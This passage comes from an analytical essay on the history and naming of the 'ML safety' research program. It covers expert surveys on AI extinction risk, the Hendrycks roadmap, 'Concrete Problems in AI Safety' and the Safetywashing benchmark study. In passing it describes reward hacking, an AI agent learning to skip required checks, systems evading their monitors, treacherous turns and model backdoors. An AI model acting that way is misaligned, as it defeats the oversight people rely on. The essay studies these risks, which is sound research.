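AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, five months after many leading scientists signed a public statement on extinction risk. It invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Asked directly about the chance of extinction or disempowerment, 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more.

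Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to respond to the survey. In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano estimated that if worried people were three times as likely to respond, the 40 percent or so of respondents who gave the risk at least a 10 percent chance would correspond to about 20 percent of the population. If the true share is p, the share among respondents is 3p / (3p + 1 − p), which equals 0.4 when p is about 0.18.

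Grace replies in the AI Impacts document that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to be keener on the survey than others, and their median was also 5 percent. This makes a large bias in the median unlikely, although the share who gave 10 percent or more could still be somewhat too high.

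*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the same question from the audience of a Harvard event on AI existential risk. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are a very different group from those who answered Grace's emails.

The AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while public discussion of extinction grew enormously. If people had kept quiet in 2021 only because they didn't believe in the risk, we would expect belief to have risen along with the talk. That it rose so little suggests that something else had held them back. Stigma is one possible explanation. Another is that the risk may have seemed less urgent then. Grace and colleagues reported that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents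 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Someone who always thought the risk was 5 percent has more reason to bring it up if she expects to live to see it. The median can also miss changes in belief, and the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes did rise between 2016 and 2022.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. Ignorance of the arguments may therefore explain some of the earlier silence, though people who were already worried would also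 have been more likely to read about them.

Field also describes a debate that was becoming tribal, with insults such as "doomer". The insults went in both directions, and being insulted this way is a different social penalty from being taken for a science-fiction enthusiast.

Experts still disagree about the risk itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI in the next several years, while others expect it. The biggest change is how openly they say so. In September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss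 of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Ten years earlier, Etzioni told a general audience that the experts weren't worried, a claim nobody could plausibly make now.

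### How to tell silence from lack of interest

In 2022 nearly half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Yet by Hendrycks's count, very few NeurIPS papers in 2021 were about safety in any sense. The organizers may have been too cautious, since so many of their readers already took the risk seriously. Or those readers may have kept their concern to themselves because they feared the consequences, in which case the organizers were right to be careful.

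The survey numbers fit both readings, but they also fit a more ordinary one. ML researchers could worry about the risk without working on it, just as most people who worry about climate change don't study it. They had their own projects and funding, and many thought the problem could wait.

A better test would compare what the same kind of researcher says in private and in public. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in 2019, when they asked researchers what they would do if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Twenty-five percent said they would speak out to the media or online. None of the surveys from 2019 to 2022 seems to have included an equivalent question about extinction, such as whether a respondent would mention the risk in a paper, a grant application or a job interview.

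Researchers could also run experiments. They could ask half of a sample to answer anonymously and the other half to answer under their own names. They could show reviewers the same paper with two different introductions, only one of which mentions extinction. Together with guesses about colleagues of the kind that Michael and colleagues collected, these would separate the main possibilities:

| Test | If speaking was safe and people knew it | If speaking had a real cost | If people misjudged their colleagues |
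|---|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous answers | About the same | Less concern under real names | Less concern under real names |
| Guesses about colleagues' views | Roughly right | Possibly right | Too low |
| Reviews of the two introductions | About the same | Lower scores when the paper mentions extinction | About the same |

People keep quiet whether a penalty is real or imagined, so the first test can't distinguish the two, but the reviewing experiment can. The experiment would also avoid most of the noise that makes ordinary acceptance decisions so hard to interpret, because the two versions would otherwise be identical and organizers could recruit as many reviewers as they needed.

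It is too late to run these experiments on the ML researchers of 2021. Apart from ICLR's published reviews, Gates's interview transcripts are probably the most useful records from the time. The interviews took place before ChatGPT made the subject familiar, and a historian could search the transcripts for researchers who said they were worried but would not tell their colleagues.

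## Whether ML safety was a different research program

Researchers with new problems or methods have an ordinary reason to use a new name, whatever they think of the old one. In the 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety by its purpose of helping people benefit from the spread of ML, and especially of reducing distant or extreme risks. On its own, this definition would cover a great deal of ML research, since improving a medical classifier also makes ML more beneficial. They narrowed it by concentrating on cases where more capable systems were likely to be less safe, and on other safety problems that they expected to get harder within the decade.

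They sorted these problems into four areas:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand hazards. Most research on attacks assumed that an attacker could change an image only slightly, but someone hiding malware from a detector can change the file in any way that gets it through. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted defenses against attacks that nobody had specified in advance.
- Monitoring means identifying hazards. One problem is calibration: when a model predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain 70 percent of the time. Models are often overconfident, so the people supervising them can't tell when to step in.
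- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even though the values are hard to specify. Clicks and viewing time are easy to measure and wellbeing isn't, so a recommender system that maximizes clicks may addict its users. Researchers could try to build a model of wellbeing that would make a better target.
- Systemic safety concerns the software and institutions around an ML system. Nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, but political misunderstandings still led to several close calls. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested ML tools that forecast events for leaders in a crisis. Researchers could test such tools on historical events, using only data from before each event.

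### Risk as a product

An early version of the safety-engineering formula that Hendrycks and Mazeika used in 2022 connects the four areas. In a footnote to the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues multiplied a hazard's prevalence by people's exposure to it and by the harm it does. Their example is a wet floor. A fan makes wet floors less common by drying them sooner. Warning signs reduce exposure, because people who notice them walk around the wet floor. Young adults are less likely than the elderly to be badly hurt if they slip. The fan corresponds to systemic safety, the signs to monitoring, and young adults' lower risk of injury to robustness. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, because it deals with hazards that the system itself creates.

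An example with invented numbers shows how this works for an ML system. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and fraudsters send the company 1,000 forged invoices a year. Filters stop half of them before they reach the agent. The agent recognizes some of the rest, so the average loss per forgery that reaches it is 200 dollars. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.5 × 200, or 100,000 dollars a year.

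| Improvement | Area | Forged invoices | Share the agent processes | Average loss on each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | 50% | $200 | $100,000 |
| Suppliers' email accounts become harder to break into | Systemic safety | 500 | 50% | $200 | $50,000 |
| A detector sends unusual invoices to a person | Monitoring | 1,000 | 25% | $200 | $50,000 |
| Training on forgeries makes the agent harder to fool | Robustness | 1,000 | 50% | $100 | $50,000 |
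| All three | | 500 | 25% | $100 | $12,500 |

Now suppose the developers also rewarded the agent for clearing its queue quickly, and it learned to skip a required check on 200 invoices a year. If staff miss half of these skipped checks and each miss costs 100 dollars on average, this second hazard adds 10,000 dollars a year. Better alignment that cut the skipped checks to 50 would reduce that to 2,500 dollars.

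Halving any one factor halves the loss from forgeries, and halving three removes seven-eighths of it, so no single method has to be perfect. This is the main argument for working on all four areas at once, and it differs from the hope of solving "the alignment problem" outright. Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a workshop talk to researchers, said he was suspicious of any "airtight silver bullet".

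However, the multiplication is this simple only if the factors are independent. Fraudsters who learn about the detector might send more forgeries or better ones. The problem would be worse with an AI system that tried to evade its monitors, since a failure of alignment could then weaken the monitoring too. Someone who expects such systems has a good reason to treat alignment as the central problem and the other areas as backup. So the disagreement about scope is partly about how independent the layers of protection would be, and nobody has the data to quantify that for existential risks.

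### Alignment as one area of four

ML safety did have a different scope from "alignment". It included defending malware detectors and building forecasting tools, neither of which aims to give a machine the right motives. But the roadmap's version of alignment was also broad. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed companies that profit by harming the public, and warned that even a well-aligned company would be part of an economy that roughly maximizes wealth, which beyond some point stops making people happier. Paul Christiano's definition covers only what a system is trying to do, so it excludes these concerns.

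In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that people used "alignment" in too many senses. One was satisfying people's stated preferences. People prefer working code and intelligent answers, so any improvement to a product can count as alignment in this sense, which he called "business alignment". He preferred Christiano's sense. He also said that some people had tried to rebrand AI safety as alignment because "safety" had come to mean little besides self-driving cars. He disagreed and thought that "safety is a fine enough word".

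Hendrycks had a substantive reason to use the word "safety", because he wanted a term broad enough to include more than alignment. That doesn't explain why he used "ML" instead of "AI", since "AI safety" was just as broad, and he and Mazeika used that name for the same four areas.

### Compared with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The best way to judge whether the program was new is to compare it with the closest earlier one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from the poor design of an AI system. It presented five problems and illustrated each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

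| Problem in 2016 | What the robot might do | What became of it in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Kept under alignment, as "unintended consequences" |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Kept under alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask the owner about every object | No heading of its own, but a suggestion that systems could verify claims too slow for people to check |
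| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Mostly dropped, apart from a remark about constraints and caution |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Expanded into robustness to rare events, calibration and anomaly detection |

Two of the five problems reappeared under new names, and a third grew into a large part of robustness and monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues openly described the roadmap as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" written with five years of hindsight.

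Much of what they added concerned subjects other than accidents. Amodei and colleagues had listed security, misuse, transparency, privacy, fairness and policy as related topics and left them to others. The roadmap made attackers, malicious users and hidden functions inside models part of the program. It also added cybersecurity and better decisions by institutions, neither of which concerns flaws in models. It still left out privacy and most work on fairness, though Hendrycks and colleagues said they strongly supported both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of Amodei and colleagues' problems with real cases to find difficulties that such frameworks don't adequately address.

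Other additions reflect changes in machine learning since 2016. There was no model like GPT-3 then, which turned out to do arithmetic although its developers had never specifically trained it to. By 2021 researchers had to find out what a model could do after they had built it, and the roadmap has a section on how they might do this. Amodei and colleagues might well have included one too if they had been writing in 2021.

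### Experiments and borrowed tools

The two papers recommend different experiments. Amodei and colleagues mostly proposed experiments in reinforcement learning. They suggested building a toy world where an agent moves a block past randomly placed vases, to see whether it can learn to avoid breaking them without being told to. They also suggested letting an agent see its reward in only 10 percent of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to test whether it still learned nearly as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues drew more of their examples from language models, image classifiers and poisoned web data, which fits Hendrycks's remarks to newsletter readers about deep learning.

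The contrast is a matter of degree. Amodei and colleagues also proposed training a speech recognizer to know when it was unsure about an unfamiliar accent, which is a calibration problem in deep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted simulated environments with sudden shocks that permanently changed later events.

Both groups preferred experiments to theory. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level", and contrasted this with their own "empirical study of practical safety problems". Drawing this distinction was boundary work in Gieryn's sense. A preference for experiments and measurable progress therefore separates ML safety from MIRI's research, but not from everything already called AI safety.

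The use of hazard analysis is more distinctive. "Concrete Problems" has no general account of risk, though Varshney had already brought ideas from safety engineering into machine learning that same year. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a risk-management framework from the US Department of Defense, replacing its category for personnel with one for ML systems. They also argued for starting work before the dangerous systems exist, citing a report for the department which found that about 75 percent of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development.

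Hendrycks and Mazeika took the borrowing further. Older methods of accident analysis trace the chain of events from a root cause to the failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that failures in complex systems have many interacting causes, including pressure to release products and how seriously an organization takes warnings. They concluded that researchers shouldn't have to show that their work directly prevents a particular failure. Making a safety feature cheaper might help just as much, because more developers would include it.

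This is a real difference from the common practice in alignment research of starting from a catastrophe and reasoning back to what would prevent it. But if indirect contributions count, almost any researcher can claim that their work improves safety somehow, so the program needed another criterion for excluding work.

### The same co-authors under another name

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", with different colleagues. "Concrete Problems" described its problems in terms of "modern ML techniques", but it called the subject "AI safety", as people often did "in public discussions". Its list of problems still became a standard reference, which makes it harder to argue that ML researchers would only listen to a paper with "ML" in its title.

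Amodei and colleagues had also already kept extinction in the background. They noted that much public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They thought one could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which in their view tended to cause "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They explained this choice in the paper itself, whereas Hendrycks explained his similar choice in a newsletter for alignment researchers. Their paper also names MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community". The main text of the roadmap names neither institution. It cites Critch and Krueger's agenda on existential safety as a commentary on safety research that considers multiple stakeholders, and a reader would have to check the references to see the word "existential".

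So at least two of the roadmap's authors knew that they could reach ML researchers, and avoid talk of extinction, without giving up the name "AI safety". They may still have had a strategic reason to change it. "AI safety" had only just come into general use in 2016, and five more years of association with existential risk could have made it less attractive. Hendrycks, the lead author in 2021, hadn't worked on the earlier paper, and co-authors don't always have much say in a title. Schulman or Steinhardt could settle much of this by saying whether anyone discussed the name.

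The overlap fits less well with the idea that the research was new enough to need its own name. Hendrycks and colleagues could accurately have called their paper "More Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

### Safety research that doesn't improve capabilities

The clearest disagreement with the 2016 paper is about side effects of the research itself. Amodei and colleagues discussed training an agent that sees its reward only occasionally and has to work out the rest. They thought this could help people oversee AI systems, and they counted it as a further advantage that the work would probably be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

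By 2022 Hendrycks considered this kind of usefulness a danger. He and Thomas Woodside used the term "capabilities externalities" for improvements in a model's general abilities that are a side effect of safety research. If advanced AI is dangerous partly because it may arrive before anyone knows how to control it, research that speeds up its arrival can do more harm than good. They thought the problem would get worse as the field grew, because thousands of new safety researchers might together add a lot to capabilities. They advised safety researchers to leave general capabilities to the rest of the ML community, and to show by measurement that their methods don't improve them.

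In his talk, Hendrycks described how researchers could fool themselves. They train a model on ten times as much data, its score on a safety test goes up, and they publish a paper about progress in safety. But the new model is better at most things, and others would have built it anyway. He wanted researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities instead. A better detector of hidden backdoors, for example, improves safety without making the model better at writing code.

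He applied the same reasoning to truthfulness, which he said combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is honest if it asserts what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Accuracy was already the main goal of machine learning, so a researcher could relabel ordinary work as safety research by calling accuracy "truthfulness". His list of general capabilities to avoid also included following instructions and being helpful, which many people at AI companies would have called alignment.

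This rule was a substantial difference, but it is unlikely to explain the name. The roadmap doesn't state the rule, although its focus on problems that get worse with capability is related. Some of the roadmap's suggestions might break the rule, because a system that adapts quickly to new situations, or forecasts world events better than people do, would be useful for much more than safety.

Another argument against the rule is practical. Companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products, and may not use one that doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern with the cost of safety features partly answers this, since developers are more likely to adopt cheap features, though they would adopt one that pays for itself even faster.

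### Measuring the difference

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure this distinction. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety. Hendrycks proposed the idea for the paper, and several of his co-authors also worked at the Center for AI Safety.

They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They put the scores of a set of language models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in a table B, with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. If the vector PC₁ holds those weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71 percent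 of the variation among 26 chat models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation near 100 percent means the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a test of general ability would. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. They treated any correlation below 40 percent as low.

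| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Oversight of very capable systems | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resisting older kinds of adversarial text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
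| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they compared benchmark scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. A company could therefore improve its score on MT-Bench or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, so safety researchers couldn't rely on general progress in AI to improve the scores.

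Calibration shows most clearly why the choice of measure matters. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and what actually happened, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives each answer with confidence c, and a fraction p(c) of the answers at that confidence are correct. The score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

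The first part measures calibration and is zero if the model is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. The second part gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration part, the correlation fell to 20.1 percent.

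Some of the paper's worst results were for benchmarks that Hendrycks had helped to create. This counts in the paper's favor, because it shows he wasn't simply counting his own program as safety research and excluding other people's. He was the lead author of the ETHICS benchmark and of ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs meant to test robustness. Scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary image-recognition accuracy.

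With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70 percent, so the cutoff for a "low" correlation is quite rough. The values around 80 percent are much more reliable, and the true figures are probably above 55. Ren and colleagues also acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of something irrelevant would have one too. They didn't cover anomaly detection, transparency or hidden backdoors because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. The organizers had recommended these areas partly because progress there seemed separate from capabilities, but the study didn't test whether it was.

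A more serious objection is to Ren and colleagues' conclusion that alignment theory, which reasons from large risks down to research problems, is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that two popular tests of whether people like a model's answers mostly measure general ability. People who worry about a treacherous turn don't think those tests would detect one. Ren and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that if dangerous failures of alignment persist in more capable models, current benchmarks don't capture them. That could be a reason to build better benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the theorists were wrong about the danger.

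Researchers could also get around the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model, which holds capabilities roughly constant. Ren and colleagues replied that such norms are weak. As an example, they said that early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted away from them.

*Safetywashing* is a quantitative form of boundary work. Ren and colleagues complained that people often accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, and that some such papers would look like ordinary capabilities work if they had different authors. They also noted that research on overseeing superhuman systems was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the wider field had shown little interest. The anatomists Gieryn described had kept phrenology out of universities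 partly by deciding who counted as a scientist, whereas Ren and colleagues proposed a rule that anyone could apply to any benchmark, including their own.

### A shared motive

These disagreements are about which problems to choose and how to judge progress, not why the work matters. Amodei and colleagues hoped their approach would stay relevant as AI systems became more powerful, and thought it would help with "both short- and long-term" risks. In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks recommended research on backdoors for almost the same reason, saying it addressed both existential risk and present-day security. The alignment theorists he criticized wanted to prevent the same catastrophes, but he objected that they relied on long chains of verbal argument where they could have run experiments.

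Ren and colleagues warned against the jangle fallacy, psychologists' term for the mistake of thinking that two things are different because they have different names. "ML safety" and "AI safety" are only partly an example, since the ML safety program added attackers, institutions, hazard analysis and eventually a rule about capabilities. But Hendrycks and Woodside apparently didn't think these differences required dropping the older name for readers who already used it. When they set out their approach for alignment researchers in 2022, they called it "Pragmatic AI Safety" and offered it as a complement to existing work.

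## How other researchers read the name

A year before the roadmap, Andrew Critch and David Krueger had put "existential safety" in the title of their research agenda, ARCHES. Critch later said in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he hadn't wanted to write about "AI safety" or "some other glomarization". The word comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about it, the agency said it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. To glomarize is to give an answer that would be the same whatever the truth was. A researcher who says she works on "AI safety" may be worried about human extinction or self-driving cars, and her listener can't tell which.

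Critch wanted the plain term because he thought people treated existential risk as a distant concern they could put off. In another comment, he called existential safety a cause that most people could understand and agree with, whether or not they were interested in effective altruism. Hendrycks had predicted nearly the opposite, that ML researchers would dismiss the subject if a paper dwelt on it. Neither offered evidence about how a typical researcher would react. By Critch's standard, though, "ML safety" is as much a glomarization as "AI safety", because it also covers both crashes and extinction.

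Krueger thinks the success of the earlier name, "AI safety," diluted its meaning. The name's breadth won people worried about existential risk some of the legitimacy they wanted, but researchers with no interest in extinction then began to use it too. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger says that people had popularized "existential safety" to fight this dilution.

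If Krueger is right, the organizers of ML safety should have expected their name to be diluted too. They may not have minded, since Hendrycks could hardly bring in a third of all ML researchers if they all had to worry about extinction first. Hendrycks would have seen much of what Krueger calls dilution as growth. But a large field risks drifting toward whatever is easiest to publish, and the prizes for discussing existential risk and the rule about capabilities were two ways of resisting that.

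Krueger's history also makes it less likely that "AI safety" had become too alarming to use. His doctoral thesis, written in the year of the roadmap, said that "AI alignment" had recently become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk, so to him "AI safety" was the milder term. But he knew the field from the inside, and ML researchers who had only read about it in the press could have had a different impression. Woodside and Hendrycks thought such researchers disliked both terms.

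### Two audiences for one course

An engineer from the oil and gas industry took the ML safety course soon after its release and posted a long review. The reviewer had never worked in machine learning but knew industrial safety well, and liked the idea of protecting people with several imperfect barriers instead of one perfect solution. Woodside, who had helped create the course, commented on the review.

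The chapter on cyberdefense left the reviewer unsure what "ML safety" meant. It could mean protecting humanity from powerful systems with the wrong goals, or protecting ML systems from people who want to hijack them. The reviewer had thought the AI safety field was mostly about the first. Woodside pointed out that thieves could bring about the same catastrophe by stealing a careful developer's model and using it carelessly. That explains why cybersecurity belongs in the program, but a student would have had to work it out or read about it elsewhere, because the organizers had put most such explanations in their forum posts.

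A commenter defended this arrangement because the course had two audiences: people who already worried about existential risk and people who only wanted the technical content. If the teachers dwelt on existential risk, the second group might think they had to accept the arguments before working on the problems, or might stop recommending the course to friends. The reviewer replied that in that case it might be better to remove the existential-risk chapter, since it was largely quotations from famous people. It offered little to anyone who wanted the arguments, and the technical students didn't need it. Woodside said the chapter was still unfinished.

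This is one person's reaction, and a better chapter would have addressed most of it. But the suggestion to remove the chapter shows how hard it was to please everyone. Without it, the course would have suited the technical students better, but they would have learned less about why the organizers were teaching it.

### Whether ML researchers needed to change

Another complaint was that the organizers made safety sound too much like ordinary ML research. A commenter on the second Pragmatic AI Safety post, which describes how the ML field works, thought it implied that researchers could make significant progress "without really changing what they're doing". ML researchers usually choose a measure of performance and try to improve it. The commenter feared that they would treat safety as a search for good measures too, and overlook any danger that nobody had measured. The commenter thought finding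 such dangers was a job for theory, which the post had dismissed.

In a reply marked as not reviewed by Hendrycks, the organizers' side said that the post only described how researchers had improved capabilities, and that later posts dealt with safety. They argued that mathematical theory had contributed little to deep learning, so it probably wouldn't contribute much to safety either. They thought someone who was sure that trial and error could never make AI safe should still work on theory, but they weren't sure of that themselves. The commenter answered that theorists had worked out some attacks on image classifiers before anyone saw them in real systems, and that plenty of people were already doing trial-and-error engineering.

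The complaint isn't quite fair to the program, because Hendrycks asked researchers to stop counting general improvements as safety work, which for many would have been a considerable change. But he mostly wanted them to apply their existing methods to new problems, and some people think those methods are inadequate. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ML researchers normally try to show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do even in the worst case. If a model succeeds on 99.9 percent of a test, the safety researcher should be more interested in the 0.1 percent where it fails.

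In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment and closely related subjects for good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie was the only person coding them. Still, if their authors had the same habits as other ML researchers, bringing in people who already worried about existential risk would not by itself have produced better standards of evidence.

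### The candor objection

Critch's complaint about glomarization suggests a moral objection to the roadmap, although he didn't make it himself. A researcher may spend years on a topic, so she needs to know why it matters to decide whether to work on it and which version of it to study. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought existential risk was an important reason to work on their problems, but they kept it mostly implicit because they expected readers to dismiss it. So the readers most likely to reject this reason had the least chance to examine it. They missed a strong reason to do the work if the risk is real, or a chance to dispute it if it isn't.

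One reply is that Hendrycks published his reasons, in the newsletter note and, more briefly, in the roadmap's appendix. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to the objection about readers. A doctoral student who found the roadmap through Berkeley's blog had no particular reason to check a newsletter written for alignment researchers. She could easily have learned the motive behind the name, but only if she had suspected there was something to learn.

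The other reply is that the problems are worth solving anyway. Many are, but this defense is weaker where knowing the unstated purpose would change the research. Suppose a student testing a backdoor detector must choose between simple planted triggers and complicated ones. For securing today's image classifiers, simple triggers may be the better choice, because attackers use them. Woodside and Hendrycks worried that a real treacherous turn would be much more complicated, so a student who knew their purpose would have a reason to take the extra trouble of testing complicated triggers. Knowing the purpose also matters for setting priorities, because someone who trusted the authors' ratings of importance without reading how they had defined the scale would have been relying on a standard she might not share.

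So the objection has some force against the roadmap's main text, at least for the problems where the purpose matters to the design, but very little against the letters "ML". Readers would have learned no more about extinction if the same roadmap had been called "Unsolved Problems in AI Safety", which was Critch's point about the older name.

Leaving a motive unstated is also a practical risk, because readers who discover it may trust the next paper less. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about the distance between safety researchers and universities, Krueger says that until recently most academics considered people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Milder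 vocabulary might avoid that suspicion at first but confirm it if readers later discover the motive. Hendrycks reduced this risk by publishing his reasons himself.

Some of the distrust has nothing to do with vocabulary. Transformer also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers who study the insides of models don't engage with the main academic venues and so keep rediscovering known methods. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ML venues, and some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The organizers addressed such complaints by running a workshop at NeurIPS and sending their students to the existing literature.

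### Safety engineers and their vocabulary

Engineers were assessing the safety of power stations and aircraft long before ML researchers took up the word. Several specialists in that field think AI researchers have borrowed its terms without its methods. They were mostly writing about "AI safety", so their criticism applies to the ML safety program only where its organizers did the same.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which began as a 2020 workshop paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe tested the 2016 paper's vocabulary on real failures. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its human operator was looking at a phone. The lack of supervision went beyond the operator, because Uber's managers had a way to review operators' behavior but rarely used it. The accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal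 Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much and did nothing.

Both companies had the safety feature a technical paper might recommend, but people failed to use it. Raji and Dobbe also described a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which a Texas hospital had invested $62 million. Privacy laws kept its developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug on the evidence of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but Watson did not change its advice on lung cancer. Raji and Dobbe concluded that a list of ways a system can depart from its designers' intentions misses much of what goes wrong in practice.

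These critics wrote before the roadmap existed. Hendrycks and his colleagues partly answered the criticism by including institutions in their program, but most of the problems in the roadmap concern the model. An anomaly detector might have warned Uber's managers about their operators, but it would have helped only if the managers read the warnings.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, took the argument further in a response to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. He follows the engineer Nancy Leveson in separating reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does its own job consistently, whereas safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it and the rules they follow. Dobbe therefore concludes that an AI model can't be safe in isolation. A facial recognition program can be reliable and still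 do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots have live measurements and know how to respond to surprises.

He doesn't discuss the name "ML safety", but his view implies that it is a worse name than "AI safety". Machine learning is the component, and the name could encourage researchers to look for safety inside it. Hendrycks and his colleagues would probably agree that a safe model isn't enough, since they wrote about nuclear near-misses that happened with reliable weapons. They still put most of their effort into models, which is reasonable because their readers build models.

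In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, objected to the way AI researchers connect "safety" with "alignment". She defines safety as preventing a system from harming the people and things around it. Engineers also write system requirements, which state what the system is supposed to do. In her example, a system requirement for a self-driving car is that it must get into the correct lane before it turns. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than two meters per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and cause a crash by doing so.

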